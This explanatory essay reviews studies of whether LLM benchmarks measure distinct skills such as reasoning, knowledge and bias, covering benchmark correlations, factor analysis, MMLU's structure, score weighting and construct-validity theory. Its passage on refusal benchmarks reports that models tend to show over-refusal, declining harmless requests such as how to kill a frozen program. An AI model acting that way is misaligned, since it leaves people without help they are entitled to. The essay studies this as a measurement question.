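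The measure of prediction was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using two abilities instead of one. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as being asked how to kill a frozen computer program.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from a second ability |
|---|---|
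| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the third row should show the largest gain of the first three, but a pair of reasoning benchmarks gains slightly more. The method does separate refusal from over-refusal, so it can detect distinct traits. But this is an easy case, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions, which a single ability cannot fit. The result doesn't show that the method would detect two distinct skills that improve together.

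### Does format explain the agreement?

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. With three kinds of format (multiple choice, free responses matched against a key, and free responses graded by a language model), the regression coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero.

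This evidence is weaker than it looks because a language model graded nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of grading method from the effect of skill. The tenth refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. This result is consistent with a format effect, but it comes from only one benchmark.

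The bias benchmarks come closer to a real grid, because several of them score race and gender separately. If these scores measured racial and gender bias, a model's gender scores on different benchmarks should agree. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed much better, by 0.72 on average, compared with a gap of only 0.25 in the invented grid.

A benchmark can also agree more with tests of another skill than with tests of its own. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The correlation of model rankings by BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues,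 BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were released.

These results held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024, except that a check on one over-refusal benchmark was no longer statistically clear in these smaller groups.

### General ability and model size

Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability from their correlations. Removing it could still reveal differences between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks if some depend on it more than others. Ryan Kearns tried something similar in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using model size as a rough stand-in for ability.

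Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between two parts was 0.64. The correlation reached 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and fell to 0.11 between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying. When Kearns fitted a curve to remove the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

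So size explains part of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from format, since the leaderboard presents all 19 tasks as multiple choice and scores them the same way.

Kearns next used factor analysis, which tries to account for many scores with a few hidden quantities. The usual version produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size accounted for nearly half the variation in that factor, so Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a proxy for size. Kearns's own version treats size as an influence on the hidden abilities and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It produced three sizable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

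According to the thesis, this version removed the misleading dominant factor. But a version with the S-shaped curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore seems to account for most of the change, and the number of abilities inferred from the scores depends partly on which curve the analyst assumes.

Kearns also tested whether the new factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

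Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and sorted the benchmarks by abilities taken from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They couldn't get this grouping to fit. The grouping that did fit had a general factor shared by all the benchmarks and a second factor combining reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

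### One score for 57 subjects

MMLU gives a single score for exam questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined the answers of 1,000 open-weights models to all 14,042 items. They divided the items as the benchmark's designers had, with 3,153 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in everything else.

They estimated that STEM and non-STEM ability correlate at 0.965 across models, and they could confidently rule out a value above 0.99, so the two abilities are not identical. Allowing for two abilities also improved the prediction of hidden answers, but only slightly. The total gain was 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability) over about 700,000 hidden answers, which raises the probability assigned to a typical answer by a factor of roughly 1.0003.

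Paquin and Jain offer thin evidence for their stronger conclusion, that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts and not reasoning. They computed nine features of each question's wording, such as the depth of its grammar, which together explained about 3.6% of the differences in difficulty. After the strictest corrections, only one feature's relation to difficulty differed between the two halves. Questions with more named entities were harder in STEM but not elsewhere. The designers' division also separates recall from reasoning poorly, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge, because it puts college biology in the STEM half and formal logic in the other.

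Of the top 50 models by overall score, 22% were not in the top 50 for STEM. But when models were ranked on random sets of items as large as the STEM half, 14.4% of the overall top 50 dropped out, and when they were ranked on random sets of whole subjects, 22.4% did. Most or all of the change in the top 50 could therefore happen with any subset of that size.

### What an average assumes

Raji and colleagues object to how benchmark makers choose the datasets in a suite such as GLUE. Their objection also applies to the label "language understanding", because nobody has shown that those datasets represent language understanding in general.

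The best reply is that the choice of tasks hardly matters if every task reflects the same general ability. Psychologists make a similar argument about intelligence tests, where quite different sets of puzzles rank people in much the same order. Kearns's figures support this reply. If eight tasks correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts that their average will correlate with the average of eight other tasks of the same kind at (8 × 0.64) / (1 + 7 × 0.64), or 0.93.

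This is a good defense of using averages to tell strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't help much at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close. Dehghani and colleagues found that six different models could rank first, depending on which SuperGLUE benchmarks they averaged. Even where the ranking is sound, the agreement doesn't justify the name "language understanding." The tasks might have that in common, but their scores would agree in the same way if the common factor were model size or practice with multiple choice.

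An average can also be useful when the benchmarks don't measure a common ability. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not rise and fall together, because the doctor wants to know about all of them. A benchmark suite could work the same way, but its makers would have to justify each component and its weight, since changing either would change what the total means.

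Weights can change a ranking even when nobody chose them deliberately. MMLU gives every item equal weight, so the non-STEM subjects make up 77.55% of the score. A model that gets 80% on STEM and 60% on the rest scores 64.5% overall, while a model that gets 60% on STEM and 70% on the rest scores 67.8%. If STEM and non-STEM counted equally, the first model would win by 70 to 65. Weighting benchmarks equally, as SuperGLUE does, treats a point on one benchmark as worth a point on any other, even though benchmarks differ in how hard a point is to gain and how much guessing contributes.

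### What would justify a skill name

These studies test existing labels. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Timo Freiesleben asks what would justify applying a label such as "reasoning" to a language model, and compares three answers from psychology.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argue that researchers must justify the conclusions they draw from a score and how they use it. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a nomological network, so "reasoning" means whatever has the right tested relations to other measures.

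Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity. Borsboom's account would require evidence that reasoning is a cause inside the model, but research on the inner workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behavior such as addition. Messick and Kane's account gives little help in deciding what reasoning is.

Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. The theory divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a number series or working through a syllogism, and relates reasoning to other broad abilities. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, check that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. That score should correlate with a score for working memory and be independent of a score for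 emotional intelligence.

The last prediction will be hard to satisfy because stronger models tend to do better even on unrelated tests. Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit categories drawn from the same theory is another reason for caution. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one, but would usually suspect the benchmarks first when theory and scores conflict, because methods for validating them are still immature.

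A team could always keep the label "reasoning" by adjusting either the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben recommends writing the network down before collecting any scores, which limits this risk because readers can at least see which predictions failed.

Borsboom objects to the whole approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if reasoning does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence counts against the label. That seems right, and it makes the network better for rejecting skill names than for establishing them. Freiesleben also thinks that finding the expected correlations partly justifies the human vocabulary even if no such cause exists. That is harder to accept, because people who hear that a model "reasons" expect more from it than a pattern of scores.

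*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) draws on Campbell and Fiske, treating any observed result as the sum of a trait, an effect of the method and random error. It proposes to separate these by giving a model the same request in many forms, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning the model a persona. Each answer becomes a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together, and the paper measures how much a model's answers depend on wording by how far its answers to paraphrases lie, on average, from their center.

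Suppose a model's English and French answers differ by 1.5 units. If its answers to English paraphrases also differ by 1.5 units, switching languages has no more effect than paraphrasing, but if they differ by only 0.1, the language matters a great deal.

This framework cannot settle whether a benchmark should be called a "reasoning" benchmark. Sakhawat and colleagues restrict it to text whose meaning changes gradually, which rules out formal logic, arithmetic and code, where replacing a plus with a minus changes the meaning abruptly. The traits they consider are a model's stability, its position on an issue and the range of views it will express, none of which is a language skill. They have not yet filled their grid with data, so their claim that the three traits are independent is untested. The framework does provide a way to look for effects of method within one model, which the network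 lacks.

### Many models and one model

Correlations across models depend on how the models differ, so they can't detect a skill that every model has to the same degree. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, was one of the benchmarks Desai and colleagues dropped because the best and the median models scored about the same. All those models may be good at answering such questions, but the benchmark can't rank them reliably, so its correlations are uninformative.

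A high correlation also doesn't show that two abilities are the same within a model. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models have usually trained on more text of every kind, so knowledge and reasoning could improve together across models while remaining separate within each one. To find out, researchers would have to change one ability in a model and see whether the other changed. Huang and colleagues did something close to this when they trained BERT on one commonsense dataset and found that it scored barely above chance on another.

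Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included many near-copies and represented 50 combinations of base model family and size. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the available models change quickly. A correlation estimated from one year's models might not hold for the next year's.

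Even when two abilities are very strongly correlated across models, they can differ in an individual model. Paquin and Jain put STEM and non-STEM ability on the same scale and found that 83.5% of models had nearly equal values. But Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability, more than four times the typical spread of such gaps. Neither the overall correlation of 0.965 nor the model's average MMLU score shows this difference.
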